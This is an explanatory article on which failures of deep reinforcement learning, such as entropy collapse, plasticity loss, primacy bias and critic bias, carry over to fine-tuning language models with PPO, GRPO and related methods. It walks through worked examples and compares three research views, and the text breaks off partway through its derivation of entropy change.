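# Which failures of deep reinforcement learning return when language models are fine-tuned

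## How reinforcement learning trains controllers and language models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers developed deep reinforcement learning mainly on video games, board games and simulated robots, a field called control RL here, and documented several ways that training goes wrong. Reinforcement learning was later applied to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first large-scale use on them to InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI trained in 2022 with an algorithm from control RL. Whether the failures of control RL carried over with its algorithms depends on what the two settings have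 in common, which includes most of the mathematics.

### The vocabulary, on one arithmetic problem

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" It writes its response one token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at a time. When the model stops, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, 408, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The state $s_t$ at step $t$ is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the probability the model gives each possible next token in that state, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. In a video game, the state would be the screen and the action would be a button press. One complete response is an episode, like one play of the game.

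The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Control researchers usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. For language models, $\gamma$ is commonly 1, as Yang and colleagues note, because every response has a finite length. The return in the arithmetic problem is therefore the final reward of 1 or 0.

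The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return that the current policy would get from that state onward. If the model solves 17 × 24 in 60 percent of its attempts, the value of the prompt alone is 0.6. Once the model has correctly written "17 × 20 = 340", it might finish correctly 80 percent of the time, so the value rises to 0.8. If it had written 360 instead, the value might fall to 0.1. The exact averages are unknown, so a second network, called the critic, learns to predict them.

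The advantage measures how much better an action did than expected:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. If the line "17 × 20 = 340" counts as a single action, its advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Entropy measures the randomness of the policy in a state:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

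The sum runs over all possible tokens. A model that gives two tokens a probability of 50 percent each has an entropy of 1 bit. If it gives one of them 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits, and repeated samples will nearly always be the same token.

### The policy-gradient update and PPO

Training aims to raise the expected return, written $J(\theta)$. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which to move the weights:

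$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes that the policy itself generates. The update makes each token the model wrote more likely if its advantage $A_t$ was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

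*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why the same formula applies to both robot control and text generation. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. The physics of a robot or the rules of a game affect which episodes occur, but computing the update does not require differentiating through them.

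REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, uses the raw return instead of the advantage. Every correct response then pushes up the probability of all its tokens, while an incorrect one has no effect because its return is 0. Subtracting a baseline such as $V(s_t)$ reduces the noise in the updates. It leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. With a baseline of 0.6, a correct answer to 17 × 24 has an advantage of +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6.

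Generating episodes is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, however, the current policy no longer matches the one that produced the data, and further steps can wreck it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the damage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

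The ratio $\rho_t$ (rho) is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. It starts at 1. The clip function limits it to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is often 0.2. For example, if a token had probability 0.50 when the model generated it, there is no incentive to raise that probability above 0.60 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.40 when the advantage is negative. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the incentive to correct a probability that has moved in the wrong direction.

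Schulman and colleagues tested each variant of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because training on one task ended with a policy far worse than random. PPO's full objective adds a squared-error term that trains the critic and, optionally, an entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping the policy random. Schulman and colleagues used the bonus on Atari games but not on the robot tasks.

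### Two ways to estimate the advantage

PPO normally relies on its critic for the advantages. The method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the surprise at a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

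This is the reward $r_t$ received at the step, plus the critic's prediction for the next state, minus its prediction for the present one. GAE adds up the surprises from the present step onward, giving less weight to the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The hat marks an estimate, $l$ counts steps into the future, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far into the future the sum effectively extends.

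Suppose the model solves 17 × 24 in two moves. It first writes "17 × 20 = 340" and then finishes the calculation correctly. The critic predicts 0.6 at the start and 0.8 after the first move. The first surprise is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the second, when the reward of 1 arrives, is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of the first move is 0.2 and depends only on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.4, the actual return minus the initial prediction. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, it is 0.39.

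The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 1$, errors in the critic do not bias the policy update, but the estimate includes all the random variation in the rest of the episode. Lower values remove much of that noise but allow the critic's errors to bias the update. Schulman and colleagues considered bias the worse of the two, because unlimited data would average out the noise but not remove the bias. Any $\lambda$ below 1 also shrinks the final reward at every step back toward the early tokens, which is a problem in long responses.

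Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons: for a language model the critic is typically another network about as large as the policy, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and sets

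$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from the group's average. If two of eight responses to 17 × 24 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same number, the decisive multiplication and the filler words alike, and the numbers then enter PPO's clipped objective.

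When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Shen and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation also removes the original scale of the rewards, which has side effects for reward size.

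### Where the reward comes from

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Next, they usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example responses by raising the probability of their tokens given the prompts. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on answers it produces itself, so developers need some way to score them.

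In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. The score can be any number and is only a proxy for human judgment. RLHF suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as in the arithmetic problem, so it needs tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of openly documented models and training methods, introduced the name and added RLVR as a final fine-tuning stage.

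Both can include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

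with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ (beta) for the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the current model is three times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 1.1, and with $\beta = 0.04$ a reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.96.

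According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the KL penalty keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering. PPO implementations for RLHF usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many RLVR recipes now turn the penalty off entirely, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration.

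### Pass@k

The usual score for a trained model is its success rate on a single attempt, or pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each try fails 64 times in a row with probability $0.95^{64}$, or about 0.04, so its pass@64 on that problem is about 96 percent. At large $k$, pass@$k$ therefore depends little on how reliable a model is and is close to the share of problems it can solve at all.

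The two scores can therefore rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others gets 50 percent on both pass@1 and pass@64. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving each problem gets 5 percent on pass@1 and 96 percent on pass@64. Real differences are much smaller. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO variant called GRPO-CARE beat plain GRPO by half a point on average pass@1 across five mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 1.1 points on pass@4. Gaps this small may be noise, but they illustrate why pass@1 alone is not enough to determine how the range of problems a model can solve has changed.

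### The two settings side by side

| | Control RL | Language-model fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Usually random | Pretrained, often followed by SFT |
| Data | Often replayed many times | Mostly fresh, with few gradient steps per batch |
| Actions | A few buttons or motors | Tens of thousands of tokens |
| Reward | Often frequent during the episode | Usually once, at the end of the response |
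| Transitions | Often stochastic, though many simulators are deterministic | Deterministic in single-response tasks |
| Gradient updates | About 156,000 in PPO's robot benchmark | Roughly 140 to 9,000 per pass over the data in *DeepSeekMath* |

The largest difference between controllers and language models is probably the starting point. A control policy normally begins by acting at random, whereas a pretrained language model can already write a plausible solution. *Odysseus* (2026) compares both starting points within one game. A pretrained model that processes both images and text learned with roughly half as much experience as a small network trained from scratch, even though the small network was helped by a hand-picked set of 8 button combinations. With the original 22 combinations, the small network made only slow progress.

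A language model chooses among 32,000 to 128,000 possible tokens at every step, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few of these tokens, so the search is far narrower than the vocabulary size suggests. This concentration also means that a language model starts reinforcement learning with much less randomness than an untrained controller.

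The difference in data reuse depends partly on the algorithm. Deep Q-learning, which produced the early Atari results, stores past experience in a buffer and trains on it repeatedly. PPO discards each batch after training on it, but in the robot benchmark it made ten passes over each batch first. According to Lambert, language-model training commonly takes one to four gradient steps per batch, and *DeepSeekMath* took one. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's clipping applied to less than 5 percent of the loss on average in their RLHF runs, a sign that the policy barely moved between batches.

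Rewards in Atari games and in MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator, accumulate over an episode, while a language model typically receives its reward only at the final token (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, 2025). This is a difference of degree, because some control problems, such as Go, also have sparse rewards (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025), and some language-model trainers score each reasoning step separately.

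Yang and colleagues call deterministic transitions a key distinction of reinforcement learning on language models. When a model writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. In a game, the environment may also be random. But Lambert notes that many control environments are deterministic too, including common versions of CartPole, the textbook task of balancing a pole on a cart. The distinction also weakens for agents, because a language model that searches the web or runs programs gets back text it did not write.

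The number of updates can be calculated from published settings. Schulman and colleagues trained for a million time steps, in batches of 2,048 if a single simulated robot supplied the data. Ten passes over each batch in groups of 64 make 320 gradient steps per batch, or about 156,000 over the whole run. *DeepSeekMath* used around 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each, a batch size of 1,024 and one update per batch. One pass through the questions takes about 9,000 updates if the batch size counts responses, or about 140 if it counts questions. Its learning rate was also lower, at 0.000001 compared with 0.0003, but the networks differ so much (seven billion weights compared with two layers of 64 units) that the learning rates alone are a poor guide to how far each policy moved.

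### The five failures

In entropy collapse, the policy's randomness falls to near zero. Sixty-four responses to the same problem are then nearly identical, so training has almost no alternatives to compare.

Plasticity loss is a decline in the network's ability to learn from new data or a new objective. The network may still perform well on what it has already learned.

Primacy bias is overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. It can occur together with plasticity loss, but it is defined by which data caused the damage.

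Value bias is a systematic error in the critic's predictions. For example, the critic might always rate the opening tokens of a response too low. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out over many samples.

Reward scale sensitivity means that the result of training depends on the numerical size or spread of the rewards. For example, giving a reward of 100 instead of 1 for a correct answer to 17 × 24 can change the policy that training finds, even though the best policy stays the same.

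## Three views of how far the failures carry over

Four of the five failures are defined only by a measurable symptom: falling entropy, slow learning, wrong value predictions, or results that change with the size of the reward. The definition of primacy bias also includes a cause, the early data. The difference matters because one symptom can have several causes, and a remedy can remove a symptom without revealing which cause produced it.

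A critic might rate the opening tokens of every response too low because it started from unsuitable weights, or because the reward at the end of the response fades before it reaches those tokens. Training the critic before the policy starts to change would correct the weights, and raising $\lambda$ to 1 would stop the fading. Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, would remove the error in either case, so GRPO's success would not show which fault caused the error.

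Researchers disagree about whether the symptoms of control RL's failures return in language models, whether they have the same causes, and whether the same remedies work. This section groups their arguments into three views. On the inheritance view, fine-tuning has the same failures for the same reasons and should use the same remedies. On the strong-start view, pretraining changes the problem so much that many control techniques become unnecessary or even harmful. On the new-causes view, the symptoms return but have different causes, so the remedies need redesigning. Most of the researchers cited below write about a single failure, and none takes a position on all five. Some papers support more than one view.

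### Inheritance: the same loop, the same failures

Nothing in the training loop is specific to games or robots. A policy generates its own training data, and the network has to keep learning as that data changes with the policy's improvement. Generating fresh data also takes a lot of time and compute, so developers have a reason to train on each batch several times. An early mistake can then damage both the weights and the data the policy generates next. In supervised learning, by contrast, a model that overfits its first thousand examples still receives the same next thousand as any other model.

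In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Zichuan Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument about primacy bias, taking their definition directly from control RL. They argue that a language model that overfits early writes poorer responses and then learns less from them, so the harm compounds. They add that a model that learns too little from each batch improves too slowly to write better data for the next one. They therefore want to reuse each batch more, for three to five passes, with some protection against overfitting.

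Control researchers faced the same dilemma and combined heavy reuse with resets. The method that Zichuan Liu and colleagues propose, LoRR, borrows a reset called shrink and perturb, which mixes the current weights with an initial set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, a weight that training has moved from 1.0 to 1.5 goes back to 1.4. In control RL, the initial weights are usually fresh random ones. Mixing those into a language model would destroy much of what it learned in pretraining, so LoRR adapts the method by using the weights from before fine-tuning instead.

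The argument also covers only part of language-model reinforcement learning. Zichuan Liu and colleagues separate strictly on-policy methods, such as PPO and RLVR, from off-policy ones such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses. They are concerned with DPO and similar schemes that collect a batch and then train on it for a while. To demonstrate the damage, they trained a model on one small batch 200 times, far more than is usual in language-model training. Their argument is therefore best read as a claim that primacy bias should return if developers reuse data as heavily as control researchers do. It gives less reason to expect the bias in a GRPO run that discards every batch after one step.

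*When RL Fails after SFT* (Runze Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the change from SFT to reinforcement learning, when a network that has imitated fixed examples has to follow a different signal on text it writes itself. The paper argues that after too much SFT, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a single token at each step, and some weights lie far from their pretrained values, in a region where small changes have abrupt effects. Reinforcement learning can then barely reshape the model, a problem the paper calls plasticity loss. The proposed remedy, Rejuvenation, is again a kind of reset. It averages the over-trained model with the base model and returns the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their base values.

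Their definition of plasticity is broader than the usual one, however, and covers any ability of an SFT model to improve through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to 17 × 24 in all 64 attempts. Every reward is then 0, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. By this definition the model has lost plasticity, even if its network could learn perfectly well from other data. The cause would be a lack of varied responses rather than a network that can't learn, but returning to the base model's weights could help with either problem.

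### A strong start: a different problem

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has little need for PPO's clipping and critic. These protect an untrained controller from large, noisy updates, but a language model behaves far more predictably after pretraining and SFT. In the Llama model they examined, the most probable token held about 60 percent of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens held more than 90 percent. They reason that this concentration makes destructively large, noisy updates unlikely, so reducing the noise further isn't worth the bias it introduces.

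They also attribute earlier reports that REINFORCE was too noisy for language tasks to experiments that began with random or weak models. On this account, the quality of the starting model determines whether REINFORCE works, and vocabulary size matters little.

Ahmadian and colleagues also conclude that one can treat the whole response as a single action, because RLHF has a single final reward and deterministic transitions. There are then no intermediate states to evaluate, so no critic is needed. Their preferred method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. If two of eight answers to 17 × 24 are correct, a correct one has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a wrong one has 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat PPO on all three combinations of model and dataset they tried.

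The argument about noise may not extend much beyond those experiments, which used RLHF and contexts of 512 tokens. A model solving a hard mathematics problem may write many thousands of tokens, and each is another random choice. The argument about the reward does extend to long responses, since a program that checks the final answer also gives a single score. But treating a long response as one action has the same drawback as GRPO, because it penalizes a correct early calculation for a later mistake.

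Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, go further and argue that the entropy bonus, a standard control technique, does harm in language models. An Atari player has about 10 actions, and a random one usually leaves the game in a playable state. A language model may choose among 150,000 tokens, almost all of them senseless at any given point. A bonus that spreads probability over the whole vocabulary could raise each senseless token's probability by only one in 100 million and still move 0.15 percent of the total probability to nonsense.

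The error then accumulates over the response. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of an invalid token at each step (here a different quantity from PPO's clipping limit), the chance of writing $T$ tokens without one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a response stays valid 61 percent of the time at 500 tokens and about 0.03 percent of the time at 8,000. This is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that the effective vocabulary is small, because the unlikely tokens do no harm until a bonus makes them more likely.

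The calculation assumes that one bad token ruins everything after it. Huang and colleagues say that this often happens in reasoning, but a model that checks its work can sometimes recover, so its chances of success would fall more slowly. The argument also doesn't show that extra randomness is useless. Huang and colleagues propose redesigning the bonus to cover only plausible tokens, which also fits the new-causes view.

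A strong pretrained policy starts with less randomness to lose before its responses become identical. An argument that pretraining protects against unstable updates therefore does not apply to entropy collapse.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that in GPT-style models, greater size delays but does not prevent plasticity loss, the decline of a network's ability to learn. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, which keeps weights small during pretraining, and found that a base model with worse scores can end up ahead after further training. These results weaken the strong-start view's premise that a large pretrained network keeps its ability to learn. However, neither comes from reinforcement learning, so they do not show that the failure occurs in RLHF or RLVR.

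### What defenders of critics reply

The main objection to critics is that they bias the updates, but defenders argue that they need not. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) attributes the bias to bootstrapping, the use of the critic's later predictions in place of actual rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no bootstrapping and the critic serves only as a baseline, so an inaccurate critic makes the updates noisier but does not bias them.

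The evidence from Ahmadian and colleagues is compatible with this reply. When they varied $\lambda$ in PPO, the reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell as $\lambda$ fell. The $\lambda = 1$ setting still used a learned baseline, so the experiment is stronger evidence against bootstrapping than against critics. In their comparison with REINFORCE, a simple average of past rewards did at least as well as the learned baseline, which suggests that the critic is unnecessary in short RLHF tasks but not that it is harmful.

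*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses the same property to argue for critics over models that reward individual reasoning steps, another source of detailed feedback. Errors in a step reward change the policy's objective, and the policy can exploit them. A baseline's errors leave the objective unchanged on average, though this also requires $\lambda = 1$.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, reject the idea of a general winner. They compare gradient estimates by direction. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average estimate and the true gradient, so that 1 means the same direction, and let $\nu$ (nu) measure the noise in a single response relative to the size of that average. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

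$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term but cannot improve $c$. Suppose a bootstrapping critic gives $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 100$, while a critic-free method gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses per batch, the critic's estimate is better aligned, at 0.64 compared with 0.30. With 10,000 responses, the critic-free estimate is better aligned, at 0.95 compared with 0.90. The two are equally aligned at about 3,700 responses.

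In both control tasks and language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO usually did better with small batches and that GRPO generally caught up as batches grew, though it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. The control tasks used small networks with no pretraining, so a critic-free method does not require a strong starting model. This suggests another explanation for the results of Ahmadian and colleagues, who used 256 to 2,048 responses per update. They attributed the low noise to the starting model, but the large batches may have averaged the noise away. However, Wei and colleagues did not vary the quality of the starting model, and a strong one could still reduce the batch size that a critic-free method needs.

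### New causes behind familiar symptoms

Holders of the new-causes view accept that failures occur but attribute them to the details of language-model training. Yuan and colleagues trace bad value estimates in PPO to two default choices, one of which is the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$. This setting comes from Atari and MuJoCo, where it reduces the noise in accumulated rewards. In a language model, it lets only about 0.6 percent of the final reward reach a token 100 steps earlier, so the critic learns almost nothing about the start of a long solution.

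The other default, starting the critic from the reward model's weights, has no counterpart in ordinary control RL. Developers often do this because both networks turn text into a number. But a reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. As a critic, it therefore predicts values that rise as the response gets longer, whether or not the reasoning improves. This makes early tokens appear better than they are, which Yuan and colleagues link to a collapse in response length. To prevent this, they train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning starts, and they use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic while allowing a lower $\lambda$ for the policy.

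Ahmadian and colleagues also observed short responses in their experiments. On one Llama model, responses averaged about 17 tokens with PPO, compared with 61 with RLOO. If a faulty critic was responsible, the comparison shows a weakness in that critic, not in critics in general. But other faults in training could also have shortened the responses.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, describe another error, which they call value flattening. The true chance of success can jump or drop at a decisive step, while the critic's prediction hardly moves. With one final reward and $\lambda = 1$, the critic receives the same target $R$ at every token. Its average squared error over a response of $T$ tokens, with predictions $v_t$ and their mean $\bar v$, then splits into two parts:

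$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The last term penalizes any variation in the predictions within a response. Suppose the critic scores a correct solution to 17 × 24 at two points. Predictions of 0.6 and then 0.8 give a mean squared error of 0.10, while predicting 0.7 both times gives 0.09, even if 0.6 and 0.8 are the true values. Li and colleagues add that neighboring states share nearly all their text, so training on every token repeats almost the same update many times. They propose training the critic on only a few widely spaced tokens.

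The true values still give the smallest squared error when averaged over all the responses the policy might write, so the formula does not mean that a perfect critic would be flat. But the penalty can distort the estimates of a critic trained on only a few continuations of each partial solution, as is normal with long text. Li and colleagues also found flattening in FrozenLake, a simple game of crossing a grid while avoiding holes, and it worsened as the grid grew. This weakens the claim that the cause is peculiar to language models. A single final reward and many states may be enough to cause flattening in either setting.

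Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, keep the name of a control failure but relocate its cause. The early experience that limits the model, in their account, is pretraining itself. They argue that RLVR works in a "lazy" regime, where the network stays so close to its starting weights $\theta_0$ that a linear approximation describes it well:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

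Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for an input $x$. In this regime, training mostly recombines features that the network already has. Performance improves quickly on problems that suit those features and slowly on problems that need new ones.

This reverses the strong-start view by tracing the limitation to the same pretrained start that Ahmadian and colleagues credit with making training easy. It also conflicts with the remedy of Zichuan Liu and colleagues, which moves the weights back toward the initial model. That should help if the damage comes from overfitting to early fine-tuning batches, but if it comes from pretraining, the reset moves the model back toward the problem. The two papers use the term "primacy bias" for different things, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Staying close to the pretrained start is also not proof of the limitation, since a very low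 learning rate could keep a network there even if it were fully able to learn new features.

### What a working remedy leaves open

Remedies that improved a model's scores support each view, but each improvement has more than one possible explanation. LoRR combines a reset of the weights with a changing mixture of old and new data and an added SFT loss. Even the reset alone could help for a reason unrelated to primacy bias, because averaging the weights with those of the initial model limits drift, much as a KL penalty does. Rejuvenation changes the weights and also makes an overconfident policy more varied, so either effect could explain better learning afterward.

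The success of methods without a critic is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect a strong start, large batches, or the removal of a badly trained critic. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) suggests another explanation. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on the network's internal states at earlier tokens. During training, the gradient carries information about later tokens back along those connections, and the paper argues that this approximates the information a critic would supply. The result is exact only for a simplified, continuous version of text generation, and for real tokens the approximation improves as entropy falls. If this is right, critic-free training works partly because of the network's architecture, and its success would not be a reason to expect low noise in general.

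Redesigned remedies also leave the cause of a gain unclear. Training a critic on fewer tokens, for example, reduces both the penalty on variation and the number of repeated updates, so a gain does not show which of the two causes that Li and colleagues propose was responsible. An experiment that changes one suspected cause and holds the rest fixed gives better evidence about causes than a higher benchmark score does. Li and colleagues ran one when they enlarged the FrozenLake grid without changing the training settings. Nguyen and colleagues ran another on a small image-classification task, comparing pretrained and random starting weights on the same fine-tuning data. However, a small task may leave out factors that matter in a large language model.

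### Five points of disagreement

The views lead to different expectations about each failure:

- Entropy collapse: does a language model need more randomness than its pretrained start provides? If it does, the dispute moves to whether a control-style entropy bonus can supply it or only makes senseless tokens more likely.
- Plasticity loss: does the network itself become less able to learn, or does an overconfident policy stop producing the varied responses it would need to learn from? A reset treats the network, while the lack of variety might have a simpler cure.
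- Primacy bias: which early experience does the damage, the first batches of fine-tuning or the whole of pretraining? The answer determines whether a return toward the original weights removes the bias or restores it.
- Value bias: are the critic's errors a result of settings that developers can change, or does a single reward at the end of a long response make accurate values too hard to learn? Only in the latter case would dropping the critic be more than a convenience.
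- Reward scale sensitivity: do rewards of 0 and 1, together with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, remove the dependence on reward size? None of the authors above makes this a main subject, but Wei and colleagues note that the division changes how much each group of responses counts, so a technique that removes one dependence may introduce another.

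## Why entropy falls when language models are trained by reinforcement

In control RL, a policy often settles on one way of acting before it has properly tried the alternatives. The policy gradient itself is partly responsible. Suppose a game has two buttons and the policy keeps a score $z_a$ for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

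If the policy presses the left button with probability $p$, the gradient moves the logits at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If the right button gives more reward on average but gave little in its first few tries, a policy that already presses left 99 percent of the time corrects the mistake about 25 times more slowly than one that presses left half the time. It also presses the right button only about once in a hundred tries, so it rarely gets evidence of the mistake.

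An entropy bonus counteracts this by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the reward. In a game of one press, the best policy then gives each button a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$, where $r(a)$ is the button's average reward. If the average reward is 1 for left and 2 for right, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best policy presses right 88 percent of the time and left 12 percent. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018 and tested on simulated robots, includes this bonus at every step of the return, so its policy learns to favor states in which it can stay random.

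The entropy bonus was mainly meant to encourage exploration, but Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues found another benefit in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019). In some control tasks, a more random policy made the expected return a smoother function of the weights. This allowed larger learning rates and made training less likely to get stuck at a poor solution.

Language models also lose entropy early in training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Of the total drop in entropy over 2,400 gradient steps, 73 percent came in the first 200. They also derived a formula for whether entropy rises or falls.

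### The covariance formula

A language model is a softmax policy as well, with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. Raising the logit of token $a$ increases its probability and takes probability from all the other tokens in proportion to their size. Working this through the definition of entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big)$$

The average of $\log \pi(a)$ over the policy's choices is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above or below average. It is positive for tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$, which can be called "likely" in a given state. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token is likely and increases it if the token is rare.

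One training step changes every logit by some amount $\Delta z_a$. For a small step, the effects add up:

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta z_a\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to be high together.

The size of $\Delta z_a$ depends on the algorithm. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$, where $\eta$ (eta) is the learning rate. The natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, removes the factor $\pi(a)$. The formula is then

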